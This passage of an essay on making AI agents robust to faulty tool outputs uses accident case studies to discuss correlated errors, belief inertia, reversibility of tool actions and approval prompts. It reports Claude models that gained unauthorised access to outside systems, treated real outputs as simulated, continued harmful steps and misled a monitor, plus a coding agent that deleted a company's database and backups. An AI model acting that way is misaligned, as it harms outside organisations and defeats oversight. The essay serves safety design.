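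For numerical estimates, a standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent answers:

equivalent number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

If the errors in N answers have an average correlation of r, the answers are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different small models making rough estimates of quantities. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65 independent ones, and a million answers would be equivalent to less than 1.7.

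Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee that its errors will be independent. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of Google's Gemma model and a large Qwen model from Alibaba were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A designer therefore has to measure how often two models fail together on the actual task.

Voting can still help when programs share errors. When Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, 68% of all possible groups of three programs never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Most of the flawless groups contained two flawless programs, which can always outvote the third. For tool outputs, a different kind of check is likely to add more than another model. For example, a few lines of code that add up two counts won't repeat a language model's plausible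 wrong answer.

### When a belief overrides a correct reading

Conventional software can also turn a correct reading into a wrong result, as Schiaparelli's did with its radar distance. A language model can even generate reasons to dismiss the reading itself. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a mild form of this called belief inertia. After an action, agents formed a wrong belief about its result, and a correct observation only slightly weakened that belief.

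In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four much more serious incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions were that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to it. The instruction was the equivalent of a faulty sensor reading, and the tool outputs that contradicted it were correct.

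Anthropic showed the tool outputs one at a time, without the rest of the task, to separate copies of two of the models and asked whether each output came from a real or a simulated system. It compared the copies' answers with what the original models had written during the incidents.

| Model | Outputs that separate copies judged to be real | Outputs the original model described as real |
|---|---|---|
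| Claude Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference for Mythos 5, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model often didn't address. But the original wasn't just silent, since it described 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation. The comparison for the research model is fairer, because it covers a period when that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

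When Anthropic reran one decision with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but it went ahead with the harmful step about as often as before. A direct statement that the system was on the public internet did stop the original plan, although in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The incident is therefore only partly like a sensor fault. A thermostat would behave correctly once someone fixed its thermometer, whereas Mythos 5 often continued after writing that it might be wrong.

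The timing of a warning mattered too. A reminder to stay within the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of runs when it was the last thing in the model's input, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

These results suggest that a harness could ask a fresh copy of the model to judge a tool output without the history that biased the original. This won't help when the history is needed to spot the error, as in the shopping test, where "blockchain" looked wrong only beside the user's football videos. The checker also shouldn't rely on the original model's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

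Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop can also help. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had shut down. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A 30% rate is still far too high to rely on the model's own judgement.

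### Time to pause and ways to undo

The pilots of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning began, but an agent writing a report can usually stop for an hour without harming anyone. It can repeat a query, calculate the answer another way, ask a person, or restore a file it has changed. Having time to check and correct its work is the biggest advantage an agent has over an aircraft, and it depends mostly on what the agent's tools do.

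In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 agent tools by how easily someone could reverse their effects. They rated 62.1% as read-only. Of the 203 tools that can change something, 115 fell into the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These draft ratings may overstate reversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, 75 of 148 ratings stayed the same and 67 moved towards less reversible.

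An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if someone saved all of it, the agent has permission to put it back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. Even then, undoing can cause a new error. If an agent edits a shared document, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy, the colleague's paragraph is lost. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database, where removing a table the agent had created also erased a row someone else had added later.

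*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's beliefs from its changes to the outside world, because the two need different kinds of repair. Deleting a false stock count from the agent's input doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that reversing the consequences of a bad record was the rarest capability it examined, and that reversing effects outside the system was rarer still.

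An agent can also act too fast for anyone to intervene. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports, from the founder's account, that the agent did this with a single request, causing a 30-hour outage. The cloud provider required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same storage volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. An agent misled by a false tool output could have sent the same request, though that was not the cause here. One action removed all the backups, just as one fault can affect all of a system's identical sensors.

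Requiring approval before risky actions gives people time to step in, but the requests can be frequent. Waghmare and Sufi applied one such policy to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent tasks and counted 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per task. People who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading. A delay can also change what the action does. In a test by Kim and Kang, a tool's default setting changed while requests were waiting for permission, and all 12 of those requests then had an effect the original default would not have produced.

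Extra time alone also doesn't catch a silent fault, because an agent with no reason to doubt a count won't stop to check it. The harness has to create the pause, ideally just before an action that nobody can fully reverse. Rereading a suspect count takes almost no effort, but it has to happen before the agent emails the count to a customer.

### Objections to learning from accidents

Famous accidents are a selected sample. Suppose voting among sensors failed in three crashes and prevented 300 others. Investigators would write long reports on the three failures, and most of the successes would leave no public record. A reader of those reports might conclude that voting makes aircraft less safe. Barkett and colleagues, who compare AI developers with the organisations behind three well-known disasters, say they chose their cases for the quality of the records. They accept that the cases show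 how organisations drift towards failure but not how often that drift ends in disaster.

The objection rules out using accidents to estimate how often a safeguard fails or which safeguards are worth having. A single accident can still prove that a failure is possible. In the Perpignan crash, two vanes froze at the same angle, and the system treated the wrong value as correct. Measuring how often something similar happens to agents requires experiments with a known number of trials, including some without a fault. The catalogue and shopping tests met both requirements, but their fault rates were artificial, so they measure how agents respond to faults, not how often real tools produce them.

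Another objection is that the lesson of the 737 MAX is organisational. In Barkett and colleagues' account, Boeing modified an old design because that was faster and cheaper than developing a new one. MCAS began as a minor function for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and made it depend on one sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US regulator was supposed to oversee, and managers at the regulator overruled their own engineers. On this view, telling AI developers to compare two sources doesn't address the organisational problem, because Boeing's engineers already knew about redundancy.

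This explains well why the flaw reached passengers, but an organisation that wants to be careful still has to know what to check. Better communication would have helped Mars Polar Lander's code reviewers only if someone had recognised that a brief signal could stay in memory. The redesigned MCAS also needed a technical change, because changing managers could not have made a single vane reliable.

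The organisational argument is also harder to test for AI. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the public evidence fits both companies drifting towards failure and companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest tracking how AI companies revise their safety policies over time. If the revisions follow new safety findings, the companies are probably learning, while revisions that follow competitors' releases would point to drift.

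For tool outputs, both explanations raise the question of who has to act on a failed check. A harness can withhold a false count, but someone still has to repair the service that produced it. If the agent's developer, the tool's maintainer and the user each assume another is responsible, the same fault will return in the next task, and someone will eventually remove the check because it is slow.
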